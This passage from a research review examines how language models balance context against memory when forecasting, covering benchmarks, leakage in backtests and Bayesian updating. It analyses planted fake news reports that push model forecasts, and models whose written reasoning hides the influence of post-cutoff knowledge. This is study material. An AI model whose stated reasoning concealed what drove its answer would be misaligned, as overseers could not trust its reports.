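and the copied answer otherwise. C₁ is how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy, and C₃ is how strongly it copies what it attends to. C₂ and C₄ are the equivalents for recall: attention to the subject of the question, and the strength of the stored association. Attention enters exponentially, so a small shift in where the head attends can reverse the answer even if the stored association has not changed. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the first of the network's two layers has already learned its task perfectly.

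Later work supports the general picture, though less directly. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of each head in Mistral-7B by the operation it served, leaving out attention to positions that contribute nothing. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of heads had a clear effect on whether the model followed the image or its stored knowledge. These findings are compatible, since a few heads can dominate a decision and still serve other operations.

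*Memory vs. Context?* cites the finding that heads switch roles but does not retest it. It does show that the outcome changes easily. Pythia-2.8b took 29 percent of its answers from the prompt, but 93 percent when a paragraph about plant cells separated the false capital from the question. Similar irrelevant text had the opposite effect in several newer models. Rewording the question changed the probability of the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points in one model. These results make it hard to say that a model has a fixed preference for context or memory, even on questions this simple.

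### How training creates the preference

The conflict experiments examine models that have already been trained, so they can't show why a model learned to favour one source. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each giving a date and city of birth, a university and a subject of study. Using invented biographies let the researchers control how often each fact appeared and how often a document contradicted itself.

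When each document stated a fact only once, the models learned to recall facts but could not use a passage about someone new. When documents repeated the facts in different words, the models learned both skills, because they could predict the second mention from the first. But these models then consistently followed false passages about people they knew, even though they gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.998 without a passage. This resembles the behaviour of GPT-5.5 and Claude in the previous section.

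Kim and colleagues then changed 1 percent of the facts in the first mention, so that the second mention contradicted the first. Copying now gave the right answer at most 99 percent of the time, so memory became more reliable once its accuracy passed 99 percent. The models gradually switched to their stored answers, but they lost much of their ability to use passages about new people, and their accuracy on this task ended at 31.5 percent.

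Making some people much more common than others in the training data raised that accuracy to 84 percent. The models still saw many people they had stored little about, so reading from context remained useful. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had earlier found that this kind of skew lets a model learn common items in its parameters and handle rare ones from context. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the models came to prefer stored answers for the most common 5 percent of people and to prefer the passage for the rarest 5 percent. For the rare group, they sometimes followed the passage even when they could recall the correct answer without it.

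Skew alone did not produce this pattern. Without the contradictions, the models followed passages at every level of confidence. The premise that models yield where their knowledge is weak may therefore hold only for models trained on text that sometimes contains errors.

Instruction tuning, a second stage of training on example requests and good responses, can undo this. In many of the examples, the good response stays faithful to a supplied text. Kim and colleagues tuned two openly available models on a standard set of instructions and measured how the models resolved conflicts between a passage and memory before and after tuning.

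| Model | Stored answers before | Stored answers after | Passage answers before | Passage answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 18.3% | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 71.6% |

This fits the suggestion that models treat a supplied text as the source they are supposed to answer from. But the experiment did not separate examples that reward faithfulness from the rest of the instructions, so it can't show that those examples caused the change. The effect also isn't universal. In *Memory vs. Context?*, further training lowered the average probability of memorized answers by 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3. What the further training contains probably matters more than whether a model has had any. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues made their own models rely more or less on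 passages by changing only how often the passages in the further training contained errors.

### Recognizing a name

If a model relies on context when its knowledge is weak, it must have some internal signal of that weakness. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's vectors into simpler patterns called features. Some features were active for athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for those it could not.

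Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention that later heads paid to the subject's name. Those heads normally carry facts about the subject to the final position, so reducing their attention could weaken recall and make the model more likely to copy from the passage.

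Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked the same question about an invented name, Michael Batkin. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model has not learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write.

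Neither study tested the model with a passage that contradicted its memory, so neither shows that these features determine whether the model follows the passage or its memory. The Karpathy example also suggests a problem for forecasting, because a model could recognize Tether's name without having a stored answer about the company's future.

### From capitals to forecasts

The experiments with contradicting passages all concern stable facts, such as capitals, authors and the birthplaces of invented people. The work on known and unknown names also concerns settled facts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) comes closest to an exception, because one of its question sets includes facts that change over time, but even these are facts about the past. The paper studied contradictions within a model's stored knowledge and found the most influential heads mainly in the last layers.

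None of these studies traced a forecast through a model, so applying their results to future events is an extrapolation. Part of it seems reasonable, since the heads that copy "Rome" from a sentence could presumably copy "filed for bankruptcy" from an article into the model's summary or reasoning.

The probability is harder to explain this way. An article about a bankruptcy doesn't usually contain the figure 0.95 for the model to copy. The model reaches that number through written reasoning, in which each sentence becomes part of the context for the next. A low base rate could affect the forecast at many points in that reasoning, or at none, because it isn't a rival answer in the way that Paris is.

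In their training experiments, Kim and colleagues varied only how often a particular person's details appeared in a model's training data, so their results also can't show whether general knowledge, such as how companies usually fail, would make a model less likely to follow a false report.

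## What does a model know about an event that has not happened yet?

On 16 July 2026, the Bank of Korea had to decide whether to keep its base interest rate at 2.50 percent. For *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight current models to forecast the decision as of 1 July, without any news. The models extrapolated from a long series of meetings at which the bank had held the rate, and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83, but the bank raised the rate. When the same models could search, they found reports of a split vote on the committee, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, and all eight lowered the probability of a hold to 0.30 or less.

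The closed-book forecasts were wrong but not arbitrary, because the models had learned enough about the bank to favour one outcome even though they had no stored answer.

### What remains when the answer is missing

The simplest thing a model can fall back on is a base rate. It can also extend a trend. When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, it reasoned that about one country had been signing each month. If signings arrive at random at that rate, the probability of at least one in a month is:

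1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of sound reasoning by a model that did not know the outcome. The model answered 0.67, and no country signed.

Models have also learned about the people and institutions involved, such as how a central bank usually signals a change of policy. They also have some sense of what is plausible, as the olanzapine example suggested when GPT-4o rejected a dose of 300 mg without knowing the right one. This background remains useful when a system can search. *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the documents in ordinary retrieval tasks contain the answer, whereas in forecasting they may hold only part of the evidence needed to infer it.

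How much this knowledge helps a model predict an event depends on the question. Without any recent news, a model can give a probability very close to zero that a stable, solvent government will default on its debt this month. But even if it knows a great deal about a company, it may have little reason to give a probability far from 0.5 that the share price will rise tomorrow.

The Brier score treats these two forecasts very differently, even if both are as good as they could be. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and events of that kind do happen with that frequency, the expected score is:

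p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 for the share price and about 0.001 for the default, if we give the default an illustrative probability of 0.001. So a closed-book score near 0.25 can mean that the model has little relevant information, or that the questions were about equally likely to resolve either way. Benchmarks tend to use questions whose answers are in doubt. Wang and colleagues, for instance, often asked whether a statistic would exceed its latest published value, or whether a company's earnings would exceed the midpoint of its own guidance. Scores on such questions can't show how high a probability a model assigns to a stable government continuing to pay its debts.

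### How well closed-book forecasts do

Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from finance to weather, and let each model answer with and without search. They report an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which the table converts back to Brier scores.

| Model | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
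| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Of these questions, 62 percent resolved YES, so answering 0.62 every time would have scored 0.236. That is a demanding baseline, because nobody could have known the 62 percent figure in advance. Without any news, six of the eight models beat it, Kimi K3 roughly matched it, and Qwen3.6-35B did worse. The best score without news was 14 percent lower than the baseline, and the best score with search was 27 percent lower.

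These gains are modest and vary widely between questions. Averaged over the eight models, closed-book forecasts did at least as well as a constant forecast of 0.5 on 170 of the 287 questions, and forecasts with search did so on 200. On 54 questions that matched contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, all the models were less accurate than the market price when they had no news, but the leading models matched it when they had search.

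Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate closed-book model, gained relatively little from searching and read less than one full page per question. Kimi K3 read nearly seven and improved the most. Across the eight models, the gain from search correlated much more closely with the number of pages read than with closed-book accuracy.

Search did less well on an earlier set of questions, posed in March 2026. On 232 of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.211 closed-book, 0.225 with an archive of news and 0.216 with a filtered web search, where lower is better. Lu and Zhang's small Qwen forecaster also did better without news. But the March runs allowed at most 20 tool calls on these questions, compared with 100 in the July runs, so shallower search may explain some of the difference between the March and July results.

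In the AIA Forecaster report, Alur and colleagues tested their system on ForecastBench with and without search, leaving out the supervisor and the final statistical correction. It scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 with the best search method (lower is better). Even without search, its forecasts were more accurate than the median answers from a survey of the public, which scored 0.145 and 0.151 on two versions of the benchmark.

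A score of 0.123 is about half of what always answering 0.5 would get, but always answering with the base rate might achieve much of that improvement. On Lu and Zhang's questions, for instance, the base rate would have scored about 0.127. The comparison with the public is more informative because the people surveyed faced the same questions.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports a much worse score. Nine models averaged about 0.24 on 276 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved after every model's cutoff. But human forecasters on the site scored 0.243 on the same questions in the first two weeks after each one opened, so the models' poor score seems to be due in large part to the difficulty of the questions.

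### How the forecasts age

A model's background knowledge should become less useful as the world changes after its training data was collected. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) looked for this decline in *Are LLMs Prescient?* using Daily Oracle, a set of 31,510 questions that language models generated from news stories published between 2020 and 2024. One question is whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. About half of the questions are true-or-false, and the rest have four options.

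Average closed-book accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 64.7 to 50.7 percent over the period, and random guessing would score 50 percent. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 58.3 to 51.7 percent, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, shows the expected pattern most clearly. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 66.8 percent on questions from 2022, 56.4 percent on those from 2023 and 51.6 percent on those from 2024. However, the decline did not always speed up after the cutoff. Dai and colleagues report rates of decline before and after the cutoff for five models, on both multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of these ten cases and more slowly in the other four, including GPT-4 on true-or-false questions.

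Some of the decline also comes from refusals, which became more common in some models and which Dai and colleagues counted as errors. This pushed Mixtral-8x7B's true-or-false accuracy down to 36 percent in 2024, far below chance. Declining to predict the future is different from forecasting badly, and a refusal may even be a sign that the model can detect, to some extent, that it lacks the answer.

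In 2024, more than two years after its cutoff, GPT-3.5 still answered 56 percent of the true-or-false questions and 43 percent of the multiple-choice ones correctly. The true-or-false score is only slightly above chance, but the multiple-choice score is well above it. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong options, which a language model invented, may have been less likely than what really happened. If so, GPT-3.5 was partly ruling out implausible outcomes, which requires no knowledge of recent events.

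Accuracy rose when the models received recent articles through search, but it still declined over the years. When Dai and colleagues gave the models the article each question was written from, accuracy approached 90 percent, though even then most models declined slightly. The researchers attribute this to outdated internal representations, meaning that a model trained on older text is worse at interpreting new text. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it directly. If it is right, an old model may be worse at judging what a recent report implies, in addition to lacking recent facts.

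A newer experiment, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), shows how quickly news goes out of date. Agents forecast 330 events of January to March 2026 while an archive released each day's new articles. The questions offered no options, so the agents had to name the possible outcomes themselves. By the end, 24.8 percent of GPT-5.5's top answers were correct, compared with 17.9 percent when the archive stopped at the first day of the simulation. Even a model with the most recent training data would therefore be out of date within weeks on questions like these.

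### Checking that a model does not know the outcome

To score forecasts without waiting for outcomes, researchers usually run backtests, in which a system forecasts past events as if from a date before they happened. These tests are valid only if the outcome is missing from both the model's parameters and the pages it retrieves.

The first check is to use events after the model's stated cutoff, though not every developer publishes one. Researchers can also ask the model directly about dated events, as Zhang and Stadie did. Wang and colleagues relied partly on closed-book scores. Their best model scored only slightly better than always forecasting 0.5, so they concluded that none of the models appeared to know the outcomes. That result rules out widespread memorization, but a model could know a few answers without its average changing much.

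A stricter test is to check whether each model's errors jump at its own cutoff. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, with DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff is about the end of that year. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, their scores were close, at 0.23 and 0.21. Each model's errors rose sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.17 for DeepSeek and 0.13 for GPT-5.1. If the later questions had just been harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

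Some backtests use events from before the cutoff and tell the model to ignore what it has learned since a certain date. Li and colleagues tested this by telling nine models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. The models did far better on questions from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48 percent of this advantage. It removed 91 percent for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavy news coverage makes outcomes such as election results harder to ignore.

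Sometimes the failure was obvious from the model's written reasoning. Asked as of January 2023 whether any country would join NATO that year, Gemini 2.5 Flash described how the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new membership, and gave a probability of 1.00. More often, the written reasoning showed no sign of the failure. The three models trained specifically to reason kept a larger advantage than the other six, although 98.8 percent of their written reasoning contained no detectable reference to later events.

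Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether knowledge of the outcome influenced its forecast. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a lasting ceasefire by 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro observed that such ceasefires are rare within a year and suggested 10 to 20 percent as a starting point. It then answered 4 percent. The outcome was in the model's training data and may have lowered its answer, even though the reasoning looks like an ordinary use of a base rate.

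The paper contrasts this with a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 2025, and treats the answer as unknown to the model. That looks doubtful, because the model's reasoning cites a report from 25 November 2024 and the paper lists the model's cutoff as January 2025. The broader evidence from the scores is much stronger than this pair of examples.

Stored outcomes would also distort experiments with false articles. If a model has stored the fact that a company survived, it could use that fact to reject a fabricated report of the company's bankruptcy. It couldn't do this for a real future event, so the experiment could make forecasters look harder to mislead than they are.

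### When the search returns the answer

In a backtest, even a model that has not stored an event's outcome can find it by searching the web, because the result has since been published. Alur and colleagues give the example of a forecaster asked, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price would reach 190 dollars by December. An ordinary search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that reports the later price, even if the search excludes articles published after July.

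In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, with a date filter set to the day each question opened. Of the 38,879 pages they obtained through Google, 33 percent contained information from after that date. Much of it was harmless, but for 41 percent of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, this happened for 55 percent of the questions.

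The later information reached the search results in several ways. A date filter returned a database of missile tests that was first published in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023. An article from 2016 included a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Some pages displayed the wrong date. In other cases, an omission revealed the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, one result was a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

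El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts by testing OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer.

| What the model received | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No pages | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Pages with strong or direct leaks | 0.108 | 0.014 |

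A backtest that failed to filter out such pages would have made the model appear to have considerable forecasting skill, although its genuine forecasts were on average hardly better than a constant 0.5. The median squared error of the closed-book forecasts was 0.090, which corresponds to a distance of 0.3 from the outcome, so at least half of them gave the correct side a probability of 0.7 or more. The model therefore did have expectations about these events, and they were usually right, but a minority of confident mistakes must have pulled the mean squared error up to 0.244.

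The table also raises the possibility that the benefits of search in other backtests come mostly from leaks, since clean pages improved the mean score by only 0.002. But in this test the model received an average of 73.5 clean pages at once, selected only because they contained no later information, and it could not search further to follow up on what it found.

Other studies have found smaller leaks or avoided them. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of all their search results contained information from after the forecast date. They used different search services and defined leaks differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with El Lahib and colleagues' 33 percent.

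Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that news helps even when it contains no leaked answers. They ran their July questions with an archive containing only pages that a crawler had saved before the forecast date. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the models achieved when they could also use the web. For these newer models, at least, most of the gain from search probably did not depend on pages published after the forecast date.

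### How much resistance a prior can provide

A model's prior is what it expects before it reads a report. If a report contradicts a strong prior, the model has some reason to doubt the report. For example, a model should question the source of a report that a stable government has defaulted. But a report that a share price is likely to rise contradicts almost nothing the model has learned.

None of the closed-book results measures this kind of resistance directly, but *FutureSim* provides some evidence that an existing forecast can limit later changes. In one test, Goel and colleagues started every agent from the poor initial forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Making no prediction scored zero, and misplaced confidence scored below zero. Most agents' scores improved with three months of incoming news, but none reached zero, even though the agents had been told that their forecasts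 were scoring badly. The stronger agents had achieved positive scores when they started from their own forecasts.

Keeping an earlier forecast can also help. When a search returned weak or outdated evidence, agents that could save notes often kept a reasonable earlier estimate, while agents without notes were more likely to start again and move too far towards a poorly supported alternative. This resembles the 2026 experiment in which models resisted a false sentence more often after stating their own answer. But the agents with notes could read their earlier forecasts, so the result doesn't show that an estimate held only in a model's parameters would have the same effect.

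Wang and colleagues asked models whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than 56.6 million dollars in its opening weekend. The models gave this a probability of 0.72 to 0.99, both with and without search. Some found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. The film earned 43.1 million dollars, so those forecasts were closer to the truth. The models' own expectations may have led them to dismiss the forecasts, but so may the other articles, most of which predicted a much larger opening, and this case can't separate the two influences.

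A small amount of evidence can shift a model's forecast. Wang and colleagues asked models whether Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight in India's space programme, would launch by 15 September 2026. Every model gave a probability of 0.40 or less when it had only the news archive, but four gave between 0.50 and 0.75 when they had web search instead. Two of those four cited a possible launch window relayed on social media, and gave it more weight than a newer statement from the head of the programme that the flight would come at the end of the year or later. The flight did not launch by the deadline.

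The second premise of the argument from missing knowledge is therefore true, but it establishes less than the argument needs. The models had no stored outcome for the Bank of Korea's decision or the Gaganyaan launch, but they did assign probabilities to several outcomes for each. Those probabilities are easier to change than a stored fact because they already allow for the outcome that a report describes, so a single specific article can be enough to change the forecast.

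## How far should a report move a forecast, and how far does genuine news move it?

Whether one article should change a forecast depends on how probable the event was beforehand and how often such articles appear when the event isn't going to happen. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

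new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt this year. If it will go bankrupt, a newspaper will report its preparations with probability 0.6. If it won't, an equally specific report will appear with probability 0.03, because journalists make mistakes and some firms prepare for a bankruptcy they then avoid.

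likelihood ratio = 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = 20
new odds = 1/9 × 20 = 2.22
new probability = 2.22 ÷ 3.22 = 0.69

A single genuine report should therefore move this forecast from 10 to 69 percent, and a forecaster who stopped at 30 percent would be giving the report too little weight. The market's jump after Musk announced Grok 4's release date was also large and justified.

The same report should move other starting forecasts by very different amounts. With a ratio of 20, a forecast of 50 percent should rise to 95 percent, but a forecast of 0.1 percent, such as the earlier illustrative figure for a stable government's default, should rise only to 2 percent. To judge how much weight a forecaster gave the report, we therefore have to compare the odds before and after, because the change in percentage points also depends on the starting forecast.

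### Allowing for a planter

Suppose someone wants forecasters to expect the bankruptcy and, whenever no genuine report exists, publishes a convincing fake with probability q. A report now appears with probability 0.6 + 0.4q if the bankruptcy is coming, and 0.03 + 0.97q if it is not.

| q | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 15.2 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 36% |
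| 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

If the planter is rarely active (low q), the report keeps most of its value as evidence. At q = 0.5 it is weak evidence, and at q = 1 a report always appears, so seeing one should not change the forecast. More accurate journalism makes a report stronger evidence, but the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/q. With q at 0.1, a report that the planter can imitate perfectly should never raise a 10 percent forecast above 53 percent, even if the real newspaper never makes a mistake.

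In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, a person who doesn't fully trust a signal treats it as a mixture of two processes. The planter example has this form, because the report depends on ordinary journalism with probability 1 − q and appears whatever the truth is with probability q. The paper also allows for a "backfire effect", in which a signal moves a belief in the opposite direction from usual. This can be reasonable. If a planter publishes only about sound companies, and does so with probability 0.7, then a report appears with probability 0.6 before a real bankruptcy and 0.71 otherwise, so seeing one should lower the forecast from 10 to just under 9 percent.

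In practice, nobody knows q. It is presumably higher when someone can make money on the question than when nobody cares about it, and lower when the evidence is hard to imitate, such as a filing on a court's own website. But a forecaster that ignores q in effect sets it to zero, and will move to 69 percent no matter who wrote the article.

### Two reports, or one report twice

A second report with the same likelihood ratio, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 20 again. The new odds are 1/9 × 400, or about 44, which gives a probability of 98 percent. Two reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the bankruptcy is coming, the appearance of one makes the other neither more nor less likely. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that it makes no difference whether a forecaster considers independent reports one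 at a time or all together.

If the second newspaper reprinted the first one's article, its version would have appeared whether or not the story was true. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the forecast should stay at 69 percent. Many outlets carry the same agency story or press release, so newsrooms that require two sources count independent sources, not publications, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out. The paper also cites evidence that language models normally prefer claims from institutional sources, but that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse this preference.

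Much real coverage falls between these cases. Two reporters may write separate articles after speaking to the same banker. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for the simplest version of the problem, in which k sources each make a numerical estimate, their errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ:

equivalent number of independent sources = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

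With ρ at 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than 2. The formula is only a rough guide for news articles, which are not numerical estimates, but it shows how quickly additional coverage loses value when the sources share an origin. Tests of whether language models allow for this have mostly used exact repetitions, where the claim should be counted once.

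A planter can also fake corroboration. Suppose that, whenever two genuine reports are lacking, the planter supplies a convincing pair with probability 0.1. The ratio for two reports then falls from 400 to 4.2, and the forecast should be 32 percent instead of 98. That is slightly lower than the 36 percent that a single report justified under the same planter, because a real bankruptcy is less likely to produce two genuine reports than one, while the planter is just as likely to supply two fakes as one.

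The rise in the Tether forecast from 0.15 to 0.95 multiplies the odds by about 108, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of that size for the five fabricated articles. Five independent reports would each need a ratio of only 2.55 to justify the rise. But if all five came from one source, that source's story would have to be about 108 times more probable before a real insolvency than without one. By counting each article as new evidence, a forecaster can reach an extreme probability without exaggerating the weight of any single article.

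### Choosing something to compare with

The likelihood ratio of a genuine news story is unknown, so studies of genuine news need a substitute for the correct answer. They compare a model's forecast with the forecast of a human crowd, a market price or the eventual outcome.

A single outcome shows little about whether an update was the right size, because a forecast of 69 percent can still be reasonable if the event doesn't happen, so researchers need many outcomes to judge updates this way. Prices and crowds respond to news within days or minutes, but not always correctly. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied live betting on professional basketball games, where the news consists of baskets and turnovers that everyone can see. Prices moved in the right direction, but at first they moved less than the public information justified. A model that matched such a market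 would also under-react, and a larger update might be right.

### Evidence that models move too little

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared changes in models' forecasts with changes in the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. They took a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for news from the preceding week, and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. This gave 1,613 question-article pairs. Each model forecast once as of the day the question opened, without news, and once as of the day of the article, with the article's title and headline.

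They conclude that the models' shifts were "heavily underresponsive". The six models were small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters). When they stated their own probabilities, they matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 22 to 35 percent of the time. On average, every model was further from the crowd after reading the news than before.

These numbers show that the models updated poorly, but less clearly that they updated too little. The study measures the size of updates by squaring the gap between the model's shift and the crowd's, so a shift that is too large counts the same as one that is too small. The best evidence for under-reaction comes from a simpler test where the models only chose whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The two larger reasoning models did better at this, agreeing with the crowd up to 49 percent of the time, but they chose "no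 change" too often. The smallest one often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or stayed where it was.

Three features of the design also make the models look unresponsive or erratic. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a rise from 60 to 65 percent, but any movement by the crowd counted as a change. The paper also converts the crowd's probability with a formula that yields only 0.73 when the crowd is certain, which makes the size of the crowd's changes hard to compare with the size of a model's. Most important, the crowd's change covered the whole period since the question opened. Its members could draw on everything published in that time, while the model had one headline. A perfect Bayesian with only that headline would usually have moved less than the crowd.

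Agreement fell when the models were given all the collected headlines in order, although this should have reduced that last problem. It dropped from 35 to 32 percent for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34 to 30 percent for the 8-billion one. Both models more often changed their forecasts when the crowd's had not changed, which looks more like over-reaction to unimportant news than reluctance to update.

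Larger models' forecasts also seem cautious in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same news and market prices for events traded on the exchange Kalshi. The analysis covers 1,367 events resolved by October 2025. On contracts that paid out, the models mostly gave the event a lower probability than the market did. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, rarely gave a probability close to 1, even when the market price implied near certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave forecasts closer to the market price.

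However, this comparison covers only events that happened. A model that hedges towards 0.5 would be below the market on these events, but so would a model whose forecasts are too low in general. The comparison also uses forecasts from one moment instead of measuring a change, so it can't show how the models responded to any particular article.

*FutureSim* tracks how forecasts change over time. Goel and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister with Polymarket prices and found that the forecasts moved with the market but slightly behind it. They attribute some of the delay to the news archive, which contained no social media posts. They also asked GPT-5.5 each question afresh on the day before it resolved. Its top answer was correct on 31.2 percent of questions, compared with 24.8 percent when it revised its forecasts day by day.

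The order in which news arrives shouldn't matter to a Bayesian, so the gap is a sign of inefficient updating. But it may not mean that the agent gave too little weight to the articles it read. In the daily version, the agent had to choose which of 330 questions to revisit, so it could have missed an important article altogether.

### Evidence that models move too much

The most direct measurement of update size comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They then revealed up to sixteen results from related experiments, one at a time, and recorded the model's probability after each. They withheld the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis and used its result as the correct answer.

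For each new result, they calculated the change in the logarithm of the odds, which they call the weight of evidence. Multiplying the odds by 20 therefore counts the same whether the forecast started at 1 percent or at 50. They then checked over many cases whether hypotheses turned out true as often as the updates implied, and summarized the answer as a slope, β, which is 1 if the updates were the right size on average and below 1 if they were too large.

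Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without written reasoning. When this model's update multiplied the odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better but still over-reacted. Only a model that Igoe and colleagues had trained on the task had a slope statistically compatible with 1, at 0.89.

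Except for the trained ones, the models also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which were only indirectly related to the hypothesis. They gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way. Both are mistakes about likelihood ratios, like treating an article about the stablecoin industry as if it were about Tether.

The study covers biology experiments rather than news, and half of its hypotheses were true by design, which is unusual for forecasting questions. But it avoids the main weakness of the comparison with Metaculus, because its outcomes fairly test how informative the evidence shown to the model was.

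In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave 150 questions from prediction markets to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets from before each question was created. The table averages the four models' accuracy.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
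| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 64 percent without news to 62 percent with it. The differences between categories are hard to interpret because each category had only 25 questions, so one question changes a model's accuracy in that category by 4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found a different pattern, in which news helped more in politics than in sports.

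The Brier scores in this study are best ignored. GPT-4.1 answered 88 percent of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had been on the same side of 0.5 as its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. Probably the model sometimes stated its confidence in a NO answer, and the scoring treated that number as the probability of YES.

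The individual cases are more useful because each shows a different way of misjudging a report. One question asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June. Without news, a model answered NO with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from April and May suggesting that such a rise was likely, it answered YES with 0.65. If the first figure means a 15 percent probability of YES, the change implies that the headlines were about ten times as likely to appear if tariffs were going to exceed 150 percent as if they weren't. Karkar and Chopra call this overweighting a rumour. A ratio of ten is hard to defend, because the press speculates about tariffs whether or not a government goes on to impose them.

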